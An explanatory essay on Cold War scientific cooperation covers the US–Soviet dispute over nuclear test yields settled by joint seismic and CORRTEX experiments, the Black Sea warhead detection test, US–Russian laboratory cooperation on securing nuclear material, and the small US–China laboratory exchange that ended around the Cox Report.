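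### Table tennis and the opening to China

A much cheaper showcase had come at a more useful time. In April 1971 China invited an American table tennis team to visit from Japan, where it was attending the world championships. Premier Zhou Enlai received the players in Beijing. Henry Kissinger made a secret trip there in July, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

The American and Chinese governments already wanted contact before the table tennis players met. They had been exchanging private messages through Pakistan, and both had reason to seek better relations after China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969. The players gave them a friendly way to show this interest in public after two decades of hostility, before they had agreed on anything. Apollo-Soyuz came too late to do the same for Nixon and the Soviet leaders, who had held their summit and signed their main agreements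 three years before the crews met.

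## Did joint measurements of nuclear tests settle a dispute about cheating?

For most of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons more powerful than a 1974 treaty allowed. The accusation rested largely on a mistake about geology. Seismologists had identified the mistake years before the joint experiments of 1986 to 1989, but the experiments gave both governments better evidence and made it easier for the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1990. They also required the Soviet Union to take risks that a joint space flight did not.

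### The limit and the accusation

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon had first proposed 100 kilotons, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). This history is detailed but not neutral. Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group behind two of the joint experiments, and Gregory van der Vink worked for a university consortium that installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

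The limit took effect in 1976, and both governments said they were keeping to it, but the United States did not ratify the treaty. President Jimmy Carter wanted a complete test ban instead, and Ronald Reagan wanted better verification first. The delay made verification harder because the two countries were supposed to exchange technical data once both had ratified. These data included the yields (the energy released) of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area, and the Americans did not get them until June 1988.

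Meanwhile, the US Air Force was reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. Carter's government protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. From 1981, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

### Why a legal test looked too big

Distant seismometers can measure an underground explosion from its P waves, which travel through the Earth. Seismologists calculate a magnitude from the size of these waves, then use past explosions of known yield to convert the magnitude into kilotons. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests, most of them in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens P waves, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so an explosion of the same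 yield there produces a stronger signal at distant seismometers.

The formulas in Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, make it possible to calculate the difference. For a yield of Y kilotons in hard rock, with logarithms to base 10:

- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A legal 150-kiloton Soviet test therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would give a log Y of (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.67, which is a yield of about 470 kilotons. Anyone who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test would think the Soviets had tested a bomb more than three times the legal size.

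At 150 kilotons the two formulas differ by 0.40 magnitude units, so an analyst could correct a Soviet reading by subtracting 0.40 before using the Nevada formula. American seismologists had known since the 1960s that they needed a correction of this kind. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted this but recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the government's correction at 0.2. In the example, that would reduce the magnitude to 5.88 and the apparent yield to about 260 kilotons, so a legal test would still have looked like a serious violation.

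The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused Carter's government of using the correction to explain away Soviet violations. It added that within a year, Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit. With a correction of 0.2, a legal test would have appeared to be almost twice the limit.

The accusers had some evidence. The magnitudes of the larger Soviet tests rose from 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest had averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought that local rock or slight errors in the formulas might explain the excess over the treaty limit, and an understanding attached to the treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. These figures suggest that the Soviet government did not ignore the limit but tested close to it, and perhaps sometimes just over it.

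Seismologists could also check the correction without entering the Soviet Union. Surface waves mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) used them to confirm a large difference between the sites. By 1987, according to Evernden and Marsh, the American government was moving towards the proper correction.

### What the margin of error meant

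Officials also argued that seismic measurements were too imprecise to enforce the treaty. They usually described the measurements as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300.

This made cheating sound easier than it was. If the Soviets had tested a 300-kiloton bomb, it would have had about a one-in-40 chance of looking legal and the same chance of looking like a 600-kiloton bomb. They could not have chosen which way the error went, and they would have run the risk again with each illegal test.

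Random errors also shrink when seismologists combine methods. If three independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, together they are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But the geological error made every Soviet test look too large, so more measurements of the same kind could not remove it. The surest way to correct it was to measure an explosion of known size at the Soviet site.

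### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan refused. In May 1986 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, held a workshop in Moscow on how to verify a test ban. On 28 May he signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) to put American seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to a history by Amramina and Pilipenko. The partners also agreed to put similar stations near the American test site.

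American scientists installed the first station on 9 July, as Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. Pugwash scientists had proposed automatic stations on Soviet soil 24 years earlier, but these instruments were installed within six weeks of the agreement. The researchers were pleased with their early data even though the Soviets were not testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (1986). The Soviet halt continued until February 1987, more than seven months after the first station was installed.

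In September 1987 the scientists set off chemical explosives instead, in charges of about 10 and 20 tons. The Office of Technology Assessment published a clear recording, made 255 kilometres away, of a 10-ton explosion near the test site, which was 15,000 times smaller than the treaty limit. The 20-ton charge blew out of the ground and registered a lower magnitude than the smaller ones, so how an explosive is buried can matter as much as its size.

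Three American congressmen and several reporters came to watch. A few days later Velikhov arranged for them to tour an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* by Thomas Cochran (2011), the NRDC scientist who ran the project with him. Showing American politicians a treaty violation was much riskier than showing them a spacecraft.

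The stations could not prove that earlier Soviet tests had been legal. Their clearest effect was to help American scientists get more access to Soviet territory. IRIS, van der Vink's consortium, saw that the Soviets would now accept American instruments and negotiated its own agreement with the Academy in April 1988. By 1993 it had 11 stations operating across the former Soviet Union.

But the Soviet government had agreed in 1979 to accept an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The United States withheld the equipment after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests. By then the American government was doing more than the Soviet government to block the collection of such data.

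### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and makes it shorter. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts then estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

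The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for larger tests in familiar rock. That was better than the usual figure for seismic methods, but CORRTEX needed a carefully placed cable and detailed knowledge of the site, and seismic estimates would also improve greatly with similar help. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb could change the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

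CORRTEX could not detect a secret test either, because technicians have to know where the explosion will be and prepare for it. It could help enforce a limit on declared tests but not a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had just left the government, wrote in 1988 that colleagues who opposed a ban saw such limitations in the method as "virtues", because time spent on it would help them put off a ban.

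At their Washington summit in December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to try measuring nuclear tests at each other's sites. Reagan said in a statement on 17 August 1988 that this Joint Verification Experiment was meant to help them agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). Several dozen Soviet scientists were at the Nevada site that day for an American test. On 14 September, American specialists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk.

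The first result was embarrassing for the Americans. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured their explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit of 150. American officials insisted that the true yield was below 150, and they may well have been right, since a reading of 160 was within the method's margin of error. But they were asking for more patience than officials had shown with Soviet tests, when uncertain readings were treated as likely violations. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the Americans called unreliable, had measured the American explosion at 140 kilotons.

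After the Soviet test, Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, which he called "our preferred method," was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). But the test also gave seismologists an independent American measurement of an explosion at the Soviet site, which was what they needed most.

The public could not check the result because the American government refused to release the yield of the Soviet test or of five earlier ones that the Soviets had disclosed. Van der Vink and Paine say that Moscow had given permission, though a former American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to publish. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Researchers could compare four of them with recordings from Norway, and the seismic measurements were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, as good as the figure claimed for CORRTEX. The comparison used a small sample and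 assumed that the Soviets had reported the yields honestly.

### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

On a flight back from a demonstration near the Nevada test site in April 1988, Velikhov and Cochran decided that their next project would test whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead on a ship. The US and Soviet governments were arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Critics of a ban said nobody could verify it, and the US Navy opposed giving up the weapons.

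On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy anchored the cruiser Slava off Yalta with one nuclear missile aboard, and scientists carried out seven experiments. The American team held a germanium detector, which can distinguish gamma rays of different energies, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of measurement and sent a KGB officer to enforce the limit, but the Americans collected 24 minutes of data by adding setup and calibration periods. They detected uranium and plutonium.

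Soviet helicopters with neutron detectors found the warhead from much further away, at about 70 metres. They used a Soviet Navy system called Sovietnik, which Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009) describe in their own article on the experiment. A large detector on a vessel alongside could not distinguish the warhead from natural radioactivity in the ship's steel, and another on shore was too far away.

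The results helped settle a disagreement among Soviet scientists. Velikhov had repeated a colleague's claim that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away, but an earlier study by American and Soviet scientists had estimated a range of tens of metres. The experiment supported the study's estimate.

The experiment was a much weaker test of whether inspectors could detect cheating, because the Soviets had chosen the ship and left the warhead unshielded. Both teams agreed that a shielded warhead, or one near a reactor, would be extremely difficult to find with such detectors, so an inspector who detected nothing could not be sure that a ship was unarmed. The experiment is still a standard reference on the problem, and Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) discusses it in connection with finding a warhead inside a satellite.

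Cochran told General Colin Powell, the top American military officer, that the Soviets would probably remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships if the Americans did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because he saw no effective way to verify it. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow made the safety of Soviet weapons a far more urgent concern. President George H. W. Bush announced in September that the United States would remove its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge a week later. Neither pledge included joint inspections, so the two leaders were not relying on detectors like those on the Slava.

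### What a ceremony could not have revealed

The measured explosion at Semipalatinsk gave Americans a new way to judge what the Soviet armed forces were doing, which the handshake in orbit had not, by helping them reinterpret old evidence. The Soviets had conducted about 278 underground explosions between 1976 and 1990, and foreign stations had already recorded the larger ones. A better formula for estimating yields at the site could change the estimates for those tests, and the Soviet government couldn't alter the recordings. The correction was most reliable for tests in similar rock nearby.

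It also mattered that the Americans measured the yield themselves, with a cable beside the bomb, so they did not have to trust the Soviet figure. If the Soviets had exploded a 150-kiloton bomb and announced that it was 100 kilotons, seismologists who believed them would have underestimated every later test by a third, and an illegal 225-kiloton test would have looked legal.

Opening the test site was also a credible signal, because a government that had regularly exceeded the limit would have had good reason to fear an accurate calibration. The Black Sea experiment put military secrets at risk. Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that Gorbachev had ordered the navy's warhead to be made available despite his strong objections. Khariton was right to worry about the measurements. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had used them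 to work out the warhead's general design, though he thought this did the Soviets no harm.

The Soviets still controlled these demonstrations, deciding where foreigners could go and for how long, and a government could allow one measurement while hiding something elsewhere. The experiments were good evidence that the Soviet Union was willing to accept inspection of declared tests, but weaker evidence about its intentions in general.

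### Who ended the dispute?

In a February 1990 report, the Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviets of "likely" violations. It said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit, which left open whether the Americans had misread the evidence. On 25 September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new rules for measuring tests on site.

The scientists deserve some of the credit. Velikhov could take an idea directly to Gorbachev, and the NRDC could agree to a project that the American government did not want. Together they put American instruments near a Soviet test site two years before the governments measured each other's explosions. The later IRIS network can be traced to their work. Cochran, who has an interest in saying so, argues that politicians give far more attention to a demonstration than to a report.

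Gorbachev's choices mattered more. He had halted testing before the NRDC project began, and monitoring made the halt more credible and better publicised. He also made the warhead available even though his own weapons designers objected. Velikhov's proposal was good, but without Gorbachev he would probably have had nowhere to carry it out.

Reagan's preference for CORRTEX did more to determine the form of the 1990 agreement. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that, after the testing halt failed to win over the Americans, Soviet negotiators had wanted "not to offend" them while larger arms agreements were under discussion. The Soviets may therefore have accepted CORRTEX to improve relations rather than because scientists had persuaded them it was best. Even without the NRDC, the two governments would probably have settled the dispute as the Cold War ended, though perhaps later and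 with less seismic data.

Both countries already claimed to observe the limit, so the Senate's approval changed how they checked tests more than what they tested. Other pressures did more to stop Soviet testing. After two tests leaked radioactive material in February 1989, a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded that the Semipalatinsk site be closed. The last test there took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991. The Soviet Union's final test was at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, in October 1990.

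The specialists who met in 1988 later helped build cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, but the treaty has not ended American suspicions. In 2020 the US State Department concluded that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield and might have failed to give the notice that the 1974 treaty requires. Joe Biden's administration reached the same conclusion in 2022, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a hawkish American think tank. These accusations concern explosions far smaller than 150 kilotons, so a better formula for measuring large tests cannot resolve them.

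## What did cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories achieve?

After the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian scientists who had designed nuclear weapons for use against each other's countries began working together to protect Russia's uranium and plutonium from thieves. By 2010 the United States had helped improve security at 110 Russian sites. The work made theft harder, and it probably started sooner because the scientists trusted each other. But their governments never trusted each other in the same way, and Russia ended most of the cooperation in December 2014.

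### From test sites to secret cities

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side on the 1988 test measurements. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, recalls that before then the Americans had only glimpsed their counterparts at a few conferences, where the Soviets disguised where they worked (Hecker, 2017). In 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team in 1988, invited American scientists to Sarov, a city that the Soviet government had removed from maps to hide the weapons laboratory there. The Americans came home with proposals for joint research and an invitation for their directors.

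Hecker got little support in Washington until the second half of 1991. By then the Soviet Union was falling apart, and President George H. W. Bush feared that its weapons scientists would take their knowledge abroad. In February 1992 the directors of the two Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and two weeks later Hecker and five colleagues landed at Sarov. Yuli Khariton, who in 1989 had objected strongly to letting Americans examine a Soviet warhead, welcomed them on the tarmac.

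The Soviet Union had dissolved less than two months earlier. The lab-to-lab programme (direct technical cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories) therefore had Soviet origins, but almost all of the work was with Russia.

During the visit the scientists drew up a long list of problems to work on together, including nuclear theft, emergency response and the safety of warheads during dismantlement. Hecker heard that White House staff said the document did not exist and threw their copy away. The energy secretary, James Watkins, approved cooperation only in basic science. The scientists had a plan before the American government wanted one, so a change in American policy cannot explain the plan's origin. But they could hardly have met to write it without the political changes that had opened Sarov.

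### Thieves with security passes

Russia inherited about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and between 18,000 and 25,000 warheads. These estimates come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. Terrorists could make a bomb with as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium, so 600 tonnes would be enough for at least 24,000 bombs.

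The Soviet government had protected this material by watching nuclear workers closely and severely punishing those who broke the rules. Bunn (2016), reviewing a history of the laboratories' cooperation, adds that the system was mainly meant to keep out American spies. Much of this system collapsed with the Soviet state. Weapons work shrank, and the Russian nuclear complex became "economically desperate", according to *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* in Issues in Science and Technology. Guards now had to worry about employees who were allowed in the building and badly needed money.

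Some material did reach the black market. In January 2007, news media reported that Georgian authorities had caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. A bomb would need at least 250 times as much, but the case showed that the danger was real.

### Joint experiments and bricked-up windows

The scientists began with physics. In late 1993 the laboratory at Sarov sent Los Alamos an explosive device by FedEx for an experiment on superconductors in extremely strong magnetic fields, according to CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together*. The two laboratories later ran more than 25 joint series of experiments and produced over 400 papers. Hundreds of scientists, engineers and technicians took part, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. Washington mainly wanted to prevent accidents, theft and the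 loss of expertise, but the scientists also wanted to do interesting research. Hecker thought the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did, so he worried about protecting military secrets but not about giving away general scientific knowledge.

In 1994 the laboratories began working directly together on the security of nuclear material. The first improvements took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put tamper-evident seals on containers, and new rules required two people to be present whenever someone handled the material. Installing motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerised accounting usually took another 18 to 24 months.

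The accounting was important because fences do little to stop theft by insiders. Technicians measured how much material each building contained and recorded it in a database, so that a later count could reveal a loss. Radiation detectors at the gates could catch someone carrying material out. The Russians also improved the American methods. In the 1990s they found a serious bug in American accounting software that could make material disappear from the records, as Matthew Bunn noted in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

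The cooperation later spread to warheads. The Russian Navy let a few Americans into its storage sites on condition that they kept the work secret. Byron Gardner, who led the American side of these upgrades, recalled that his team could not tell even colleagues at their own laboratories about the work. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, calls it "an incredible risk" for the navy's commander to admit American weapons scientists. The laboratories also developed ways to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads. Hecker says they eventually worked on almost everything on the 1992 list.

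### Participants and auditors

Hecker edited the fullest history of the programme, *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), which contains accounts by more than 100 participants. The title comes from Lev Ryabev, a former head of the Soviet atomic ministry, who said that in the nuclear age the two countries were in the same boat and "doomed to work together". In a column adapted from the book, Hecker (2016) argues that cooperation helped avoid a nuclear catastrophe and let Russia reduce its arsenal safely, and that the Russian nuclear complex lost no secrets.

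The book has the usual weakness of participants' histories, but its Russian contributors make it more convincing because, by the time it appeared, they had little to gain at home from praising American help. In 2015 Hecker's two Russian co-editors told him that political circumstances "would no longer allow" them to publish a joint book with him, so they planned a separate Russian edition. One contributor from Sarov, Vladimir Yuferev, argued that Russia still needed better accounting and a stronger security culture, although his government had told an international summit in 2010 that it had no vulnerable nuclear material.

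The American audits are a useful check on these accounts. By September 2006 the United States had spent more than $2.2 billion on security at nuclear sites in Russia and other countries, including $920 million to protect Russian warheads. The Energy Department said it had "secured" 175 buildings containing nuclear material, but it counted a building as soon as the quick improvements were finished, and 51 still needed more work. Officials admitted that for most buildings the quick improvements alone did not meet all their goals.

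GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) reported that security had improved at 73 warhead sites and 37 material sites. The Americans had upgraded 195 of the 214 buildings they planned to upgrade at those material sites. They had much less success persuading Russia to store its uranium in fewer places. They had hoped to clear 50 buildings and five whole sites by 2010, but managed only 25 buildings and one site. The Russian government also refused to let them work at three major plants that mass-produced nuclear weapons material, which were among the most important sites.

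In 2007 the Russian atomic agency, Rosatom, refused the auditors access to every site it controlled, so they visited four others. They relied heavily on American officials and records, so the audits are a better check on how the programme counted its results than on how well Russian guards behaved when no Americans were there. Auditors also can't count the thefts that stronger doors and better records prevented. Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably have been significantly higher without the cooperation. That is reasonable, since the upgrades began when Russia could least afford to make them itself, but nobody can say how much higher the risk would have been.

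### Does sharing safety technology require trust?

In "Keep your enemies safer" (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why some nuclear safety technologies are easier for states to share with rivals than others. An official can describe a simple safeguard in a speech, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and can't fully write down. Experts have to pass this knowledge on by working together, and each side then risks revealing sensitive information. Sharing complex safeguards therefore requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, according to the summary of Ding's argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

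Permissive action links are coded locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on them during the Cold War because a renegade Soviet officer with a working bomb would have endangered Americans too. The basic idea is easy to explain and gives little away, but a detailed design is much more sensitive because it could help a rival defeat the locks on American weapons. The rival might also suspect that the Americans had hidden a flaw in any design they offered.

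However, the locks are only modest evidence for Ding's claim about trust. Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to keep control of their weapons, and they had capable engineers. Once they knew the idea, they may not have needed to trust anyone to use it.

The work on nuclear material is a better test. The two governments began cooperating on it in 1993, but Bunn says progress was at a "glacial pace" until the laboratories took a direct part in 1994. The scientists then quickly installed modern systems in a few buildings and began planning for the rest of the country. Russia's weakness and American fears did not change much in that year, so the scientists' earlier research together is a more likely cause of the sudden progress. But Bunn isn't a neutral witness, because he advised the White House and helped shape the early cooperation. The first year of official talks may also have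 made the later progress possible.

Later events also fit Ding's argument fairly well. Talmadge, in *Striking a Balance*, finds that the work went best when officials set the goals and raised the money while scientists planned and oversaw the technical work. In Talmadge's account, it faltered from the late 1990s mainly because bureaucrats took too much control. Bunn, in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles*, also blames cautious bureaucracies, but adds secrecy, mistrust and political disputes. The remaining sites were often the most secret, and Russia might have kept them closed even if scientists had stayed in charge.

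Ding is probably right about tacit knowledge. Americans could install a camera in a few weeks, but a Russian site took much longer to learn to test its own defences, plan for repairs and take theft by employees seriously. When cooperation ended, American teams still worried about how well sites tested their security systems and about their security culture. Cooperation also stayed superficial where access was poor. In China, for example, American officials had mostly been limited to training, demonstrations and exchanges of good practice by 2010.

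Some researchers have applied these lessons to AI, and Ding's work might help to assess one of their ideas, "Permissive Action Links for AI". RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of these locks that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But it also warns that technical help with safety could make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that incident reporting and methods of managing risk may be safer topics. If Ding is right, governments can also discuss those topics without much trust, but limiting talks to them would leave out the safety methods that most depend on tacit knowledge.

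### American money and Russian weakness

Money doesn't explain why the scientists first wanted to work together. The Russians invited the Americans to Sarov in 1990, before the Soviet collapse and before Congress had approved any aid. Hecker thinks the Russians were more eager than the Americans because they sensed sooner how dramatically their country was changing. They may have hoped for support, but they first proposed scientific research.

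American money did far more than friendship between scientists to determine the programme's size. The Energy Department eventually spent over $1 billion improving the security of nuclear material in Russia, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020). In 1993 the United States also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 bombs, to be diluted into fuel for power stations. The deal gave Russia a commercial reason to get rid of the uranium.

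Russia's weakness also made its government more willing to admit foreigners, and the government became more reluctant as the country recovered. By 2010 senior Russian officials were telling American auditors that Russia's nuclear material was fully secure and that they saw little value in further help. They wanted Russia to be an "equal partner" with the United States. If access had depended mainly on trust between scientists, it should have become easier as the scientists got to know each other better.

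Russia's weakness was also an unreliable basis for cooperation because it let Russian leaders describe the 1990s as a time when the United States took advantage of their country. Hecker replies that this was untrue of the nuclear work, which benefited both sides. But Russia did receive American aid, and few governments like to be reminded that they accepted charity from a rival.

These conditions would be very hard to reproduce with China, whose government does not need American money to protect its AI laboratories. A proposal for cooperation on AI safety would have to offer China something else.

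### How the work ended

Cooperation was in trouble well before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2010, a Russian foreign ministry official told the auditors that the main legal agreement should lapse when it came up for renewal in 2013. It did, and work with the Russian defence ministry stopped. The two governments continued some other projects under a different agreement.

In 2014 the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy in response to the conflict in Ukraine. Russian and American officials met in Moscow that December and, on the 16th, signed a declaration ending most of the security work from 1 January 2015, according to Bellona, an environmental group, citing the *Boston Globe*. Bunn told PRI (2015) that it was no longer politically possible for Russian leaders to say that their country was weak and needed American help.

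Russia ended cooperation before the Americans had finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors at one site. It also had not yet signed a $1 million contract to move another site's guards closer to the material they protected. A few projects continued, including help with Russian security regulations and improvements at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

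Congress then made it harder to resume cooperation. From the 2015 fiscal year, it largely prohibited the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from paying for new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but by 2020 none had. American officials told the auditors that the ban discouraged the two countries' specialists from keeping in touch. In 2016 Russia ended or suspended several other nuclear agreements, though Roth notes that this had little practical effect.

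### Trust between scientists and trust between states

In the book's epilogue, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) has published online, Hecker says that the scientists built a "reservoir of trust and good will" for both countries to use in future. There is good evidence that the scientists trusted each other. They handled explosives together, entered each other's laboratories and kept each other's secrets for years.

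There is much less evidence that their governments came to trust each other. Russia took a risk when it opened naval warhead sites, and it would probably have refused if it had expected the United States to exploit what it learned. But it admitted few people and kept its most sensitive factories closed and its nuclear security budgets secret. In 2012 Vladimir Putin went to Sarov, which the American directors had visited twenty years earlier, and told weapons developers that Russia would strengthen its nuclear forces. He later blamed American hostility for the end of nuclear cooperation.

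The secrecy around the naval work may have helped keep trust from spreading. It reassured Russian officers, but it also meant that very few people in either country knew how well the two sides were cooperating. Politicians who wanted to argue that the other country was a reliable partner could not cite the naval work, which was the best example.

The programme still succeeded at its main task of protecting nuclear material from theft. Locks and monitoring make plutonium harder to steal even if the presidents of Russia and the United States despise each other. The scientists didn't need to change Russian intentions, because the danger was that the Russian government would lose control of its material. Both governments wanted to prevent that, which made the problem much easier than persuading either to give up a military advantage.

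Some results were more durable than others. Terrorists cannot make a bomb from uranium that Russia has diluted for power stations, but cameras and sensors wear out, and some of the early equipment was obsolete by 2014. American teams also rated Russian sites on their ability to maintain security. The number of high ratings rose by about half between 2010 and the end of cooperation, but many sites still scored low in some areas.

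Few Americans have visited the Russian sites since 2014. Experts cited in the 2020 audit thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but was unlikely to be doing enough to prevent theft by employees. The experts could not confirm this because the Americans had lost access to the sites.

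## Can exchange help a rival's weapons programme or hide it?

Critics of scientific exchange fear that it gives military secrets to a rival, or that friendly scientists help their government hide a weapons programme, and both have happened. The exchange that American politicians attacked hardest was a small programme between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s, but nobody has shown that any secret passed through it. When it collapsed in 1999, the United States lost one of its few ways of learning about China's weapons complex.

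### A small programme with China

Early contact between American and Chinese nuclear scientists helped the Americans learn about Chinese weapons. It began in 1978, when Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation. Yang was close to the founders of China's bomb programme, and in the early 1980s he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former head of Los Alamos, to tour the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Agnew took rock samples home for his old colleagues, who wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves. Five more Americans visited in 1990. Their hosts knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists and the other three had ties to American intelligence.

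The formal lab-to-lab programme grew out of a State Department request in July 1994. The United States wanted China to sign a complete nuclear test ban and suspected it of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. American officials hoped that Chinese weapons scientists would take an interest in arms control and in protecting nuclear material, as Russian scientists were already doing.

The programme was tiny. At its peak, each of the three American laboratories gave it the equivalent of two full-time scientists, and the United States sent China no money. The scientists held workshops on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, verifying treaties and controlling nuclear exports. For the export workshop in August 1997, 18 Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from the weapons academy at Mianyang to Beijing. Prindle (1998), who managed the China work at Sandia, one of the American laboratories,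 reported in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that one of the academy's representatives said afterwards that "the government has to listen to us". China issued new nuclear export rules the same week, so the workshop can't have caused them, though it may have helped the scientists apply them.

On 21 July 1998 the partners opened their main project, a demonstration at a civilian nuclear institute outside Beijing. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, nuclear material and instruments for measuring it. The Americans added sensors, an alarm display and accounting software, so that Chinese officials and plant managers could see the whole system working. When the programme stopped, the scientists had only a preliminary schedule for trying one of the techniques at a working fuel plant.

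The Americans took precautions against spying from the start. Officials from the White House and four other agencies had to approve every topic, and counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. The visitors could not enter any area where classified work took place except the director's office. American delegations to China brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. These details come from *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of the committee's report. Marco Di Capua, who wrote its chapter on the programme, handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore laboratory, so he was partly defending his own employer.

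China also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining explosions, which would have helped to monitor a test ban. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests refused because it feared the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable, because American seismologists had reinterpreted years of Soviet tests after measuring one explosion at Semipalatinsk. By late 1998 the same institute was considering joint seismic work. The programme may have reassured it, but by then China had also signed the test ban and made the institute responsible for monitoring it.

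### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories in October, finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a version of it in May. It concluded that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles. In an overview reproduced by the Arms Control Association, the committee said China's methods included espionage, reading unclassified papers and "extensive interactions" with weapons laboratory scientists.

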